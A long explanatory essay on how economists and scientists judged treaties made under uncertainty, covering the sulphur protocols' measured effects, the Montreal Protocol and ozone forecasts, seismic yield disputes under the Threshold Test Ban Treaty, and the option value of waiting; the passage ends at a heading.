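Sulphur dioxide emissions per person were on average 49% lower in 1993 than in 1980 in the 12 ratifying countries examined in *Have international pollution protocols made a difference?* (Isaksen, 2018). The protocol's effect is the difference between that fall and the fall that would have happened without it. Nobody can observe the second fall, so economists have to estimate it from other countries or earlier years.

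Suppose Norland signs a treaty and its emissions fall from 100 to 60, while Sudland stays out and its emissions fall from 100 to 80. The simplest estimate of the treaty's effect is the difference between the two falls, or 20. This method, called difference-in-differences, assumes that both countries' emissions would have fallen by the same amount without the treaty. If Norland had already decided to close its coal plants and signed because the treaty required nothing more, the treaty caused none of the extra 20. This problem is called self-selection. The Soviet Union was a clear case in 1985 because it already planned to switch to natural gas.

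The first evaluations were mostly favourable. *Do Collective Actions Clear Common Air?* (Aakvik and Tjøtta, 2007) cites Levy (1993), Murdoch, Sandler and Sargent (1997), and Helm and Sprinz (2000) as finding that the protocol reduced emissions more than would have been expected without it. Isaksen gives less weight to Murdoch, Sandler and Sargent, who used data on 25 European countries from 1980 to 1990. The protocols covered all 25, so they had no outsiders for comparison. They could show that governments had more success with sulphur than with nitrogen oxides, but not what would have happened without a protocol.

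Ringquist and Kostadinova (2005), in *Assessing the Effectiveness of International Environmental Agreements*, treated self-selection as a central problem. They studied 19 European countries from 1980 to 1994 and ran several kinds of regression, including one with fixed effects, which compares each country with itself over time. This removes the influence of lasting differences between countries, such as the size of their coal reserves, but not of differences that change during the period, such as a new plan to build gas plants. They found that the ratifying countries had cut their emissions significantly but that the protocol had no discernible effect. Their data begin only five years before the signing, so there is little evidence of how each country's emissions were already changing.

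### Allowing each country its own trend

Aakvik and Tjøtta had a much longer record, covering 30 European countries from 1960 to 2002. Emissions in the signatories were already falling by the early 1980s, and they wanted to avoid crediting the treaty with that decline. In the 2007 working paper they therefore estimated an equation of this form:

Δ*Y*ᵢₜ = *g*ᵢ + *h*ₜ + δ*D*ᵢₜ + βΔ*X*ᵢₜ + error.

Here Δ*Y*ᵢₜ is the change in the logarithm of country *i*'s emissions in year *t*, which is roughly the percentage change. The term *g*ᵢ is the country's usual rate of change, and *h*ₜ is the change common to all countries that year. *D*ᵢₜ equals 1 for a ratifying country between 1986 and 1993, and *X*ᵢₜ covers national income and population. The number of interest is δ, the extra change in emissions per year under the protocol. A country whose emissions were already falling steadily has a negative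 *g*ᵢ, so that fall does not count towards δ.

Including the country-specific rates halved the protocol's estimated effect, from a 6.2% annual reduction in emissions (standard error 1.8 percentage points) to 3.1% (standard error 2.1). The 95% interval for the lower estimate runs from a reduction of 7.2% a year to an increase of 1.0%. Over the eight years, a reduction of 3.1% a year would leave emissions about 22% lower than otherwise, with an interval from 44% lower to 8% higher.

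Aakvik and Tjøtta also tested whether their method would find effects where there were none. They invented protocols, assigned them to countries at random, and repeated this 1,000 times. The spread of these false effects gave them a second estimate of the standard error, which ranged from 1.3 to 1.9 points depending on how they drew the countries and years. The real estimate was statistically significant with a standard error of 1.3 but not with 1.9, which came from the version most like the real protocol, where a country stayed a member from 1986 through 1993. They answered their title question with a conditional yes, but said they could not draw a definitive conclusion because of the errors.

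Their published article was less favourable. Aakvik and Tjøtta (2011), in *Do collective actions clear common air?*, used the same countries and years but let each country follow its own quadratic path, so that its rate of decline could speed up or slow down. They found no significant effect of either the 1985 or the 1994 protocol. This means that the effects could not be distinguished from zero, not that they were zero, and the wide interval in the earlier version shows how large an effect can go undetected in such data.

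### Building a comparison country

Isaksen used the synthetic control method, which compares each signatory with a weighted mixture of several countries that did not ratify the protocol. The weights are chosen so that the mixture matches the signatory as closely as possible before the treaty. If Norland's emissions in the 1970s followed the same path as a mixture of 60% Westland and 40% Eastland, the method assumes that they would have continued to do so without the treaty. The estimated effect in any later year is Norland's emissions minus those of the mixture.

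The matching gave most weight to emissions between 1970 and 1980, some to income and a little to dependence on fossil fuels. A country whose emissions were already falling is therefore compared with a mixture of countries with a similar trend. This deals with one form of self-selection, but it cannot account for a government that changed its plans around 1980 for its own reasons. France, for example, was then opening the nuclear power stations it had ordered in the 1970s, and its emissions fell on average 29 points further than those of its synthetic counterpart.

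The method needs many potential comparison countries and a long record before the treaty. Isaksen took both from EDGAR, a global database of emissions that starts in 1970. She left out Germany and the former communist countries because the collapse of the Soviet bloc changed their emissions independently of the treaty. That left 12 ratifying countries and 51 others. She used the United States, Iceland, New Zealand and Britain most often in the mixtures, so she was partly comparing the countries that signed with the two governments that waited.

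Between 1980 and 1994, the signatories' emissions were on average 18.4 points lower than those of the mixtures, on a scale where each country's emissions just before the treatment period equal 100 (95% interval 6.4 to 23.8). By 1993, emissions had fallen from their 1980 level by 49% in the signatories and 27% in the mixtures. On this estimate, the treaty caused 22 percentage points of the signatories' decline, and the rest, more than half, would have happened without it.

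To test whether chance could explain the result, Isaksen pretended that each comparison country had also signed and built a mixture for it. If the treaty had no effect, the real signatories' relative declines should generally be no larger than those of the pretended ones. No single country passed the usual 5% test. France, for example, had the fifth-largest relative decline among 42 countries. But 11 of the 12 signatories, all but Canada, had larger declines than their mixtures, and the signatories' average rank would arise by chance less than 1% of the time. That calculation treats the countries as independent. When Isaksen allowed for neighbouring countries tending to resemble each other, the result was significant only at the 10% level.

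She also removed from the comparison group every member of the 1979 convention that had not ratified the protocol, including Britain and the United States, which raised the estimated effect to 28 points. One possible reason is that cleaner technology and policies had spread to those countries, so including them made the treaty's effect look smaller than it was. The journal version, *Have international pollution protocols made a difference?* (Isaksen 2020), again concluded that the protocols had reduced emissions well beyond what would otherwise have happened.

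### Why the studies disagree

Isaksen applied difference-in-differences to her own data to find the source of the disagreement. Changing the comparison group made little difference, but adding a separate straight-line trend for each country removed almost all of the effect.

This is because such a trend is fitted to the years after the treaty as well as those before it. Suppose Norland's emissions are flat until 1985 and then, because of the treaty, fall by 3 points every year. A straight line through the whole period slopes downwards, so part of the fall that the treaty caused will be mistaken for a decline that would have happened anyway. A curve can follow the fall even more closely. Leaving the trends out causes the opposite error, because any decline that was already under way is then attributed to the treaty. Matching on the years before the treaty avoids both problems, provided that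 nothing else made the signatories' emissions diverge from those of their mixtures afterwards.

The starting date matters just as much. Ringquist and Kostadinova evaluated the 1985 protocol, and Aakvik and Tjøtta looked for an effect from 1986. Isaksen looked for one from 1980, just after governments had signed the convention. She reasoned that governments may act before a treaty binds them, especially if they expect a 1980 baseline. When she instead started from 1987, the year the protocol entered into force, she too found no significant effect.

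Her annual estimates can be set beside the dates of the negotiations.

| Year | Points below the synthetic control | 95% interval | Stage of the negotiations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1980 | 2.0 | −2.3 to 6.5 | Convention signed the previous November |
| 1981 | 13.0 | −0.2 to 20.3 | No numerical target |
| 1982 | 14.8 | 0.4 to 21.8 | No numerical target |
| 1983 | 20.5 | 10.8 to 30.0 | Nordic countries propose the 30% cut in June |
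| 1984 | 22.6 | 11.4 to 27.1 | Ten countries commit to it politically in March |
| 1985 | 16.9 | 3.2 to 22.5 | Protocol signed in July |
| 1987 | 16.7 | 7.5 to 22.6 | Protocol enters into force |
| 1993 | 23.9 | 5.4 to 36.9 | Deadline for the cut |

About two-thirds of the 1984 gap had opened by 1982, before anyone had formally proposed the 30% figure, so governments could hardly have been anticipating it. They may have been responding to the convention, to the monitoring or to domestic concern about lakes and forests. Isaksen also notes that countries whose emissions were already declining may have been more inclined to ratify. If her estimate reflects an effect at all, it is best read as the effect of the whole acid rain regime from 1979 rather than of making 30% legally binding. After 1984 the gap fluctuated but did not clearly widen, though the protocol may have stopped it from closing.

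The emissions figures are also estimates. EDGAR calculates them with one method for every country, whereas most earlier studies used the totals that governments reported. A common method makes countries easier to compare, but the figures depend on assumptions about how much pollution-control equipment each country had installed and how well it worked. Errors in those assumptions could make a treaty look more or less effective than it was.

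Researchers agree more about nitrogen oxides and the 1988 Sofia Protocol. Isaksen reports that an earlier study of 23 European countries by Bratberg, Tjøtta and Øines found that ratifying countries cut their emissions by about 2.1% more a year than the others. She estimates an average reduction of 12.9 points between 1987 and 1999, with an interval from 5.8 to 20.0. In 1994 the signatories' emissions were about the same as in 1987, as the protocol required, while those of the synthetic controls had risen by 20%. Part of this difference may be due to European Community rules on power plants and catalytic converters, which might have been adopted without the protocol.

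People who favour early commitments can cite Isaksen's results as evidence that countries that joined the acid rain regime and its protocols went on to cut their emissions more than similar countries did. The sulphur result doesn't show that a binding target was responsible, because so much of the difference appeared before there was one. People who prefer to wait can cite the studies that found no significant effect, but those studies don't show that Britain or the United States gained anything by waiting.

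The studies also don't show that better science produced a more effective treaty. The 1994 limits rested on nine more years of research than the 30% cut did, yet Aakvik and Tjøtta found no significant effect of either. Their 2007 version estimated effects of 4.0% a year for the 1994 protocol and 3.1% for the 1985 one, a difference well within the error. Isaksen also describes a simulation by Finus and Tjøtta (2003) of how far each country would have cut its sulphur if it had considered only its own interests. The 1994 targets were very close to those cuts. All of these studies measure emissions, so they cannot show whether the later limits protected more lakes and forests for each tonne removed.

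## What happened when states accepted limits before the measurements were settled?

Governments had monitored sulphur for years before they set a numerical limit on it. In two other treaties, they set the limit before the measurements were settled. In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, although American estimates of a Soviet test's size could be wrong by a factor of two. In 1987 governments agreed to halve their consumption of the main chemicals suspected of destroying the ozone layer, although scientists did not know how much ozone the world would lose.

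### Four forecasts of ozone loss

Ozone high in the atmosphere absorbs much of the Sun's ultraviolet radiation, which can cause skin cancer. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases then common in refrigerators, spray cans and foams, rise to that height, break apart and release chlorine that destroys ozone. Nobody had yet observed a loss, so scientists had to forecast it with models of atmospheric chemistry.

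The US National Academy of Sciences published four forecasts of the eventual ozone loss if CFC emissions continued: 7.5% in 1976, 16.5% in 1979, 5 to 9% in 1982 and 2 to 4% in 1984. The forecasts changed largely because chemists kept revising the reaction rates in the models. *New assessments of ozone depletion* (Jacobs, 1980) reports that the British government, in its own study, doubted the significance of such estimates. Brasseur notes that official reports after 1976 sometimes differed sharply.

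Scientists were also unsure how much harm each 1% of ozone lost would do. The Los Angeles Times (1986) cited a 1982 Academy estimate that each 1% would cause 12,000 to 30,000 more cases of skin cancer. Combining the lowest figures, a 2% loss and 12,000 cases for each 1%, gives 24,000 more cases. Combining the highest, 16.5% and 30,000, gives 495,000, about 20 times as many.

### What the negotiators knew about the Antarctic hole

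In March 1985 governments signed the Vienna Convention, a framework treaty on ozone, but failed to agree on worldwide limits on CFCs. Two months later, a British team led by Joe Farman reported that ozone over Antarctica had fallen by about 40% in the southern spring. No model had predicted this, and the team had at first suspected that its instruments were faulty. That August, American satellite data confirmed the loss.

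When delegates signed the Montreal Protocol on 16 September 1987, scientists accepted that the Antarctic ozone hole existed but still disagreed about its cause. Some blamed chlorine from CFCs, which they thought became much more destructive on the surfaces of ice clouds. Others suspected a change in the winds, or nitrogen compounds produced by solar activity. An American-led team was flying research aircraft into the hole that month. Its first results, announced two weeks after the signing, showed that ozone was lowest where a reactive form of chlorine was most abundant.

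Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, later wrote that the delegates had relied on the global models and had not discussed Antarctica. Public alarm about the Antarctic ozone hole may still have made their governments more willing to agree. The delegates knew that ozone could disappear much faster than the models predicted, but they did not yet know whether CFCs were responsible or whether other regions were at risk.

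### What the Montreal Protocol limited

The Montreal Protocol required industrialised countries to freeze their consumption of five CFCs at 1986 levels from mid-1989, then cut it to 20% below those levels from mid-1993 and 50% below from mid-1998. Developing countries with low consumption could delay each step by ten years. The 50% cut was a compromise between the United States, which had proposed an almost complete phase-out, and the European Community, which had at first offered little more than a freeze. In the preamble, the parties described their limits as "precautionary measures" and made the eventual elimination of emissions depend on "developments in scientific knowledge".

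The protocol defines consumption as production plus imports minus exports. It multiplies each chemical's tonnage by a weight for its power to destroy ozone, which is 1.0 for CFC-11 and 0.8 for CFC-113. Suppose that in 1986 Norland produced 1,000 tonnes of CFC-11, imported 100 and exported 300, and also produced and used 500 tonnes of CFC-113. Its consumption was 800 × 1.0 + 500 × 0.8 = 1,200 weighted tonnes, so from mid-1998 its limit would be half that, or 600. The weights came from the same uncertain science as the forecasts, but the parties wrote them into the treaty. A dispute about chemistry could therefore change whether Norland had complied only if the parties agreed to revise the weights.

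Governments used CFC consumption as a proxy for emissions. CFCs harm the ozone layer only after they escape, and a refrigerator may hold its gas for decades. Nobody could meter those leaks, but a few chemical companies made most of the world's CFCs, so governments could estimate consumption reasonably well from production and customs records.

Later science showed that the first limit was too weak, partly because CFCs last so long. CFC-12 remains in the atmosphere for about a century. Suppose the air holds 1,000,000 tonnes of a gas, 1% of it breaks down each year, and countries release 50,000 tonnes a year. The total grows by 40,000 tonnes a year, and it would still grow by 15,000 tonnes a year if countries halved their emissions. They would have to cut emissions by 80% to stop the growth.

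In 1988 an international panel concluded that CFCs were the main cause of the Antarctic ozone hole and that ozone had also declined over the northern hemisphere. By November 1989 a working group of the parties was comparing the existing limits with a complete phase-out (UNEP, *Synthesis Report*, 1989). In 1990 the parties used the treaty's revision procedures to agree to end industrialised countries' consumption of CFCs by 2000. The World Meteorological Organization (1998) counts eight international assessments of ozone science up to that year, five of them prepared directly for the Montreal process. This fits the argument that governments invest in research once legal duties depend on it.

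The atmosphere responded slowly. According to Earth Magazine's *Benchmarks*, a 2006 assessment found that the total abundance of ozone-depleting substances had fallen by 8 to 9% from its peak in 1992–94 and that global ozone had stopped declining. A 2022 assessment projected that ozone would return to its 1980 level by about 2040 over most of the world and by about 2066 over Antarctica.

### How much of this success did counting explain?

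The discovery of the ozone hole and a change of position by DuPont probably do more to explain why governments agreed to limit CFCs when they did than the ease of counting production or the official forecast. DuPont, the largest producer, announced in 1986 that it would support international limits. Manufacturers also expected to find substitutes for most uses if regulation made them worth developing. CFC production was as easy to count in March 1985, when negotiators failed to set a limit, as in September 1987, when they succeeded. A high official forecast was not the reason either, since the Academy's most recent figure was its lowest.

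The ability to count CFCs is a better explanation of how the treaty worked once it was in force. Governments could see from annual figures whether a party was on course. They could also restrict trade in CFCs with countries outside the treaty, which gave those countries a reason to join. Counting would not have helped much where a poor country could not afford to comply, but in 1990 the richer parties gave poorer countries a further reason to join by setting up a fund to pay for their conversion to other chemicals.

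The count was not perfect either. Smugglers sold CFCs in the 1990s, and in 2018 atmospheric scientists reported that CFC-11 emissions had been rising since about 2012, although countries reported almost no production. Later studies traced much of the increase to eastern China. The scientists discovered the increase by measuring the air, which gave them an independent check on what governments reported.

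### The choice of 150 kilotons

Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty in Moscow on 3 July 1974. They wanted an achievement for their summit because they could not agree on a larger treaty about missiles. The treaty limited underground nuclear weapon tests to 150 kilotons, about ten times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. A kiloton is the energy released by 1,000 tons of TNT.

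*The Politics of Verification* (van der Vink and Paine, 1993) describes how the Americans arrived at the 150-kiloton limit. The director of the US arms control agency recommended 75 kilotons, and Nixon proposed 100 when he reached Moscow. Secretary of State Henry Kissinger raised it to 150 after learning overnight that the Secretary of Defense would accept nothing lower. Seismic stations outside the Soviet Union could have monitored any of the three limits. Van der Vink and Paine think the Americans most likely settled on 150 because it interfered least with their weapons programme. It also removed a possible Soviet advantage, since large tests in Nevada damaged buildings in Las Vegas, while the Soviet Union had a remote site in the Arctic.

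The 150-kiloton limit was not due to take effect until 1976, and in the meantime the United States tested new warheads at two to seven times that limit. Neither country ratified the treaty that decade, though the Federation of American Scientists records that each announced in 1976 that it would observe the limit. As signatories, both also had a legal duty not to defeat the treaty's purpose, but this was narrower than a duty to comply with its terms. The limit was therefore not yet fully binding in the way the Montreal Protocol's limits were from 1989.

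### From seismic magnitude to yield

Seismic stations around the world can easily detect an underground explosion of 150 kilotons and locate it. Estimating its yield is harder. Seismologists measure the P waves, the fast compression waves that usually reach a station first, and calculate a magnitude, *m*b, from the logarithm of their amplitude. They correct for distance, average the results from many stations and convert the magnitude into a yield *Y*, in kilotons, with a formula of the form

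*m*b = *A* + *B* log₁₀ *Y*.

The constants *A* and *B* come from explosions of known yield, which for the United States were mainly its own tests in Nevada. *Seismic Verification of Nuclear Testing Treaties* (1988), a study by the Office of Technology Assessment for the US Congress, explains that hot rock deep beneath Nevada absorbs much of the energy in P waves, while the colder rock beneath Semipalatinsk, the main Soviet test site in Kazakhstan, transmits them strongly. The same explosion therefore registers about 0.3 to 0.4 magnitude units higher at Semipalatinsk. Anyone who applies the Nevada formula to a Soviet test without first subtracting this magnitude bias will greatly overestimate the yield.

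American scientists had seen the effect before the treaty. In 1965 the United States exploded an 80-kiloton device in Alaska, where the rock also transmits P waves well. Van der Vink and Paine report that the Nevada formula gave its yield as 300 kilotons.

The constants that the US government used were secret, but Khalturin, Rautian and Richards (1998), in *The Seismic Signal Strength of Chemical Explosions*, give published formulas for both sites:

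Semipalatinsk: *m*b = 4.45 + 0.75 log₁₀ *Y*

Nevada: *m*b = 3.92 + 0.81 log₁₀ *Y*

Suppose the Soviet Union tests a 100-kiloton device at Semipalatinsk, well within the limit. The logarithm of 100 is 2, so the magnitude is 4.45 + 0.75 × 2 = 5.95. An analyst who uses the Nevada formula calculates log₁₀ *Y* = (5.95 − 3.92) / 0.81 = 2.506, which gives a yield of 321 kilotons, so the legal test appears to have exceeded twice the limit.

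The table repeats the calculation for three yields, with different amounts subtracted from the magnitude before the analyst applies the Nevada formula.

| True yield (kilotons) | Magnitude | Estimate with no correction | Estimate after subtracting 0.2 | Estimate after subtracting 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5.72 | 169 | 96 | 54 |
| 100 | 5.95 | 321 | 182 | 103 |
| 150 | 6.08 | 467 | 264 | 150 |

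Subtracting 0.4 almost removes the error. Under these formulas, an analyst who subtracted only 0.2 would count any Soviet test above about 81 kilotons as a breach, including the 100-kiloton test.

Evernden and Marsh (1987), in *Yields of US and Soviet nuclear tests*, say that the US government adopted a correction of 0.2 in 1977, although studies from earlier in the decade supported at least 0.4. They checked the bias with Rayleigh waves, which travel along the Earth's surface and largely avoid the hot rock under Nevada. For 33 Soviet explosions, uncorrected P-wave yield estimates were three to four times as high as the Rayleigh-wave estimates. They concluded that the right correction for Semipalatinsk was about 0.45.

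Even with that correction, they calculated an average yield of about 175 kilotons for several of the largest Soviet tests since 1978. They did not consider this proof of cheating, because small errors in the formula or differences in the rock could explain it. In their version of the Nevada formula, a magnitude error of about 0.05 raises an estimate from 150 kilotons to 175. So although they could show that the government's correction was too small, they could not show that every Soviet test was legal.

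### The accusations

In 1976 the US Air Force centre that monitored Soviet tests began reporting yields significantly above 150 kilotons. The Carter administration protested privately, and the Soviet government rejected the claims. In 1977 the centre's scientific reviewers agreed that it should correct for the upward bias in its estimates, but they recommended only about half the correction that the data suggested. According to Van der Vink and Paine, the reviewers wanted to be sure not to underestimate a Soviet test. The smaller correction reduced the risk of missing a real violation but increased the risk of reporting a false one.

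From 1981 the US government repeatedly and publicly accused the Soviet Union of "likely" violations. *The Flawed Test Ban Treaty* (1984), from the Heritage Foundation, a conservative research group, treated the violations as fact. Officials also argued that the measurements were too poor to enforce the limit. The accepted error was a factor of two, so a test measured at 150 kilotons might have been 300. They added that such a breach mattered more than it had in 1974, because most Soviet warheads were now small enough that a test of that size could help develop them.

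A factor-of-two error means that 95% of measurements fall between half the true yield and twice the true yield. Van der Vink and Paine object that officials treated this whole range as if cheating within it would go undetected. A 300-kiloton test has about a 1 in 40 chance of appearing to be within the 150-kiloton limit. If the errors were independent, the chance of two such tests both appearing to be within the limit would be about 1 in 1,600. Tests slightly above the limit would be much easier to hide, but the Nixon and Ford administrations had accepted the factor of two because they saw little military benefit in such tests.

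The Office of Technology Assessment found that about 10 of more than 200 Soviet tests since 1974 could have estimated yields above the 150-kiloton limit. About the same number of American tests appeared to exceed the limit when analysts used the same methods. Random error explains this, since about half of all tests conducted exactly at a limit should appear to exceed it. The agency concluded that the pattern was consistent with Soviet compliance.

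These two sources are not independent, because van der Vink directed the agency's study. Paine worked for the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group that ran its own seismic stations near the Soviet test site. But the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which designs American nuclear weapons, reached a similar conclusion from its own statistical analysis and reported it to the Senate in February 1987. The administration still maintained its accusation. In June 1988 the director of the arms control agency told Congress that the United States could not yet verify Soviet compliance beyond reasonable doubt, and gave this as the reason for calling violations likely.

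### An understanding about slight breaches

The negotiators had foreseen one kind of error, that the yield of a new device might differ from its designers' prediction. In 1974 and 1976 the two governments discussed the accidental breaches this could cause. The Federation of American Scientists reproduces their understanding, under which "one or two slight, unintended breaches per year" would not count as violations. Such breaches would still cause concern, and either side could ask for consultations. In a published instruction, the State Department told the American ambassador, Walter Stoessel, to confirm these points with the Soviet side.

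The understanding allowed for errors in predicting the yield of a country's own tests, but not for errors in measuring the other country's. If an American analyst estimated a legal Soviet test at 180 kilotons, the understanding provided for consultations but included no agreed method for deciding whose figure was right.

As a partial remedy, the treaty's original protocol required each side, on ratification, to give the other geological data and the yields of two tests from each geologically distinct testing area. Analysts could then have calibrated their formulas for the Soviet sites instead of borrowing one from Nevada. But senators hesitated to approve the treaty because they doubted the yield estimates, and without ratification the United States could not obtain the data that would have improved those estimates. The exchange did not take place until 1988. An earlier exchange would not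 have satisfied everyone, because the protocol gave neither side a way to check the yields the other reported.

### The Joint Verification Experiment

The Reagan administration wanted to replace distant seismic measurements with a method called CORRTEX. Technicians lower an electrical cable into a hole about ten metres from the device. The explosion's shock wave crushes and shortens the cable, and the rate of shortening shows how fast the wave is expanding. Analysts calculate the yield from that speed and the properties of the rock.

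The administration said that CORRTEX was accurate to within a factor of 1.3. The Office of Technology Assessment thought that seismologists could do about as well if they calibrated the test sites and combined several types of wave. Combining three independent methods, each with a random error of a factor of two, reduces the random error to a factor of exp(ln 2/√3), or about 1.5. Calibration would reduce the remaining systematic error. Van der Vink and Paine report that, for a test near 150 kilotons, misjudging the distance between the CORRTEX cable and the explosion by one metre changes the estimate by about 50 kilotons. CORRTEX also requires access to the site before the test, so it cannot detect secret tests.

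In the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, the United States and the Soviet Union measured the yields of nuclear tests both seismically and with CORRTEX, a method that uses a cable buried near the explosion. Soviet scientists measured an American explosion in Nevada on 17 August, and American scientists measured a Soviet one at Semipalatinsk on 14 September. The results confirmed that explosions of the same yield produced higher seismic magnitudes at Semipalatinsk than in Nevada.

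The Nevada test also produced an embarrassing reading. Van der Vink and Paine recount from press reports that CORRTEX gave a yield of 155 to 163 kilotons, above the legal limit, while the distant Soviet seismic stations gave 140. The American ambassador to the talks said the true yield was clearly below the limit. He could well have been right, because if the method is accurate only to a factor of 1.3, even a reading of 163 kilotons is consistent with a true yield as low as 125. But his government had spent years making accusations based on readings with a larger error.

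The United States refused to release the data from the Soviet explosion, so outside scientists had to wait for other evidence. In 1989 a Soviet journal published the yields of many past tests. Van der Vink and Paine compared four of them with seismic readings from Norway, and all four agreed to within a factor of 1.3. *Seismic Magnitudes of Underground Nuclear Explosion Signals and Their Uses* (2020) also found a very good fit between magnitudes from Semipalatinsk and yields that Russia announced in the early 1990s. These comparisons support the seismologists' methods, though they depend on the Soviets and Russians having reported the yields honestly.

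In February 1990 the US government stopped alleging "likely" violations and said only that past evidence had suggested some. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed on new verification protocols that June. According to the Arms Control Association, these provided for on-site inspection as well as seismic measurements and methods such as CORRTEX. The Senate consented unanimously in September, and the treaty entered into force on 11 December 1990, seven weeks after the Soviet Union's last nuclear test.

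The limit nevertheless seems to have changed what both countries did before it was legally in force. The largest Soviet explosions stopped in 1976, and this change was too big for the disputed correction to obscure. The limit had less military effect, because the Americans had already tested their next generation of large warheads and assumed that the Soviet Union had too. Both countries kept testing below the limit and together carried out about 500 explosions from 1976 to 1990.

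### Doubt about the harm and doubt about the quantity

At Montreal the doubt was about the harm, which made it harder to choose a percentage but no harder to check compliance. Under the test ban, the limit was easy to choose because it required little of either side. But the doubt was about the regulated quantity itself, so the argument continued after the signing and turned into accusations of bad faith.

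The two treaties also differed in how soon new evidence could help. Atmospheric scientists could study the ozone layer without permission to inspect any country's factories, and their findings led to tighter limits within three years. American seismologists could refine their estimates from a distance, but to calibrate them directly they needed Soviet yield data, which they would receive under the original protocol only when the treaty was ratified. Earlier ratification might therefore have shortened the dispute, if Soviet officials had reported the yields honestly.

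The Montreal Protocol is a risky precedent because one success cannot show how often accepting limits before the science is settled turns out well. Governments restricted CFCs on a suspicion that research soon confirmed, and industry then found affordable substitutes. If measurements from aircraft over Antarctica had shown that winds caused the ozone hole, or if substitutes had proved impossible, people might now cite the treaty as a warning against acting too early.

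The test ban may reveal little about honest scientific doubt. Van der Vink and Paine argue that the Reagan and Bush administrations opposed any further limits on testing and exaggerated the uncertainty to delay them. A former Pentagon official wrote in 1988 that some in the government valued CORRTEX because it was useless for monitoring a complete ban. If these accounts are right, a more accurate seismic method might not have brought ratification any sooner. The case shows how a government that dislikes a treaty can use a measurement error against it, but not whether two governments that both wanted the limit to work would have had the same trouble.

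## Does it pay to wait, and does doubt make agreement harder?

Economists first studied the choice between acting now and waiting for better evidence as a problem for a single decision-maker. A treaty involves many governments, each of which may hope that the others will make the cuts. In that setting, better information can sometimes make agreement harder.

### The option value of waiting

The argument for waiting began as an argument for protecting nature. *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) and a separate paper by Claude Henry the same year showed that a decision-maker who expects to learn more has an extra reason to delay an irreversible development. *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (Fisher, 1997) restates the argument as a choice over two periods.

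Suppose Norland owns a marsh. Draining it now would bring in 10 in the first period and 60 in the second, a total of 70. Draining it later would bring in only the 60. Left undrained, the marsh will be worth either 100 or nothing in the second period, with equal chances, and Norland will know which when that period begins. By waiting, Norland can keep the marsh if it is worth 100 and drain it if it is worthless, which gives an average of (100 + 60)/2 = 80. Waiting is therefore better, even though Norland loses the first period's income and the marsh's average value in the second period is lower undrained (50) than drained (60).

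The option value of waiting is the gain from keeping a decision open until better information arrives. Here it is 80 − 60 = 20, the difference between choosing the marsh's later use after learning its value and choosing it beforehand. If *P* is the later value of preserving the marsh and *D* the later value of draining it, the general formula is

option value = E[max(*P*, *D*)] − max(E[*P*], E[*D*]),

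where E means the average over the possible outcomes. This is never negative, because a person who chooses after seeing the outcome can always make the choice they would have made before. It doesn't depend on any dislike of risk.

Fisher stresses that the option to postpone a decision has value only because the decision-maker expects to learn, and that the information has value only because the decision is still open. Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, points out a further assumption, that the information arrives with time whatever the decision-maker does. This assumption often doesn't hold for treaties. A government that waits for data that only a treaty would produce, as the United States did with Soviet test yields, gains no option value from that data.

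### Harm that lasts and limits that last

In the marsh example, waiting means leaving nature alone. Governments that want to postpone a pollution limit apply the same argument to a different irreversible act, spending money on compliance. The OECD gives the example of equipment that its owner cannot easily convert to another use.

Pindyck (2006), in *Uncertainty in Environmental Economics*, explains that these two kinds of irreversibility work in opposite directions. A power company cannot get back the money it spends on equipment for removing sulphur if the sulphur proves harmless, which is a reason to wait, but an acidified lake may never recover, which is a reason to act. An ordinary cost-benefit calculation favours the policy too much if it ignores the unrecoverable spending, and too little if it ignores the irreversible damage. Kolstad (1996), in *Fundamental irreversibilities in stock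 externalities*, describes the same tension between emitting less today and avoiding investment in pollution controls that may prove wasted.

Pindyck also explains which news should influence the decision. If a pollutant that stays in the air for a century turns out to be less harmful than expected, a government can relax the limit. If it turns out to be worse, the government cannot remove what has already accumulated, so the possibility of bad news is a reason for a stricter limit today. With a short-lived pollutant and long-lived equipment, the government would instead regret a strict limit if the news were good, because companies would already have bought equipment they did not need.

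A simple case illustrates the balance between the two. A limit would cost Norland 10 in the first period. Without it, that period's pollution has a probability *p* of doing irreversible harm worth 100. At the start of the second period, scientists establish whether the pollution is dangerous. If it is, Norland will have a limit from then on whether or not it acted early, so the later cost does not affect the comparison.

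If Norland can lift the limit as soon as it proves needless, acting early costs 10, while waiting costs 100*p* on average. Acting early therefore pays when *p* is above 0.10. If Norland cannot lift the limit, an unneeded one costs it another 40. The expected cost of acting early then rises to 10 + 40(1 − *p*), which is less than 100*p* only when *p* is above 50/140, or about 0.36. So if the chance of danger is 1 in 5 in both cases, Norland should act early if it can lift the limit later, and otherwise wait.

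The table adds an intermediate case, in which Norland has a 50% chance of being able to lift an unneeded limit. It also shows what happens if Norland could later repair part of the damage, reducing the total cost of the harm from 100 to 40.

| Chance of lifting an unneeded limit | Act early if *p* is above (harm of 100) | Act early if *p* is above (harm of 40) |
|---|---|---|
| Certain | 0.10 | 0.25 |
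| Even | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| None | 0.36 | 0.63 |

Agreement on the science also matters less when the limit can be undone. Suppose experts' estimates of *p* range from 0.15 to 0.60. With harm of 100, all of them should support a limit that Norland can certainly lift, because even the lowest estimate is above 0.10. They would disagree about a permanent limit, because some estimates are below 0.36 and others are above it.

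How hard it is to lift a limit depends partly on politics. In *Opposing Irreversibilities and Tipping Point Uncertainty*, Sims counts political inflexibility and sunk costs as sources of economic irreversibility, which he notes often has more effect than irreversible environmental damage. A treaty that can be amended only by unanimous agreement is inflexible in this sense. A clause that ends or reviews the limit on a fixed date makes it easier to undo, but companies still can't recover the money they have already spent on equipment. If companies expect governments to lift the limit, they may also put off the investment needed to meet it.

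The precautionary principle gives governments only partial guidance on whether to wait. Gollier, Jullien and Treich (2000) trace its appearance in international agreements to the mid-1980s. In the version adopted at Rio de Janeiro in 1992, governments declared that a lack of full scientific certainty should not be a reason for postponing cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. This version does not specify how likely the damage must be before a government should act. Gollier and colleagues say that the existing theory of risk management was not very good at providing efficient rules when information about the damage is still arriving.

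### Before anyone knows who will gain

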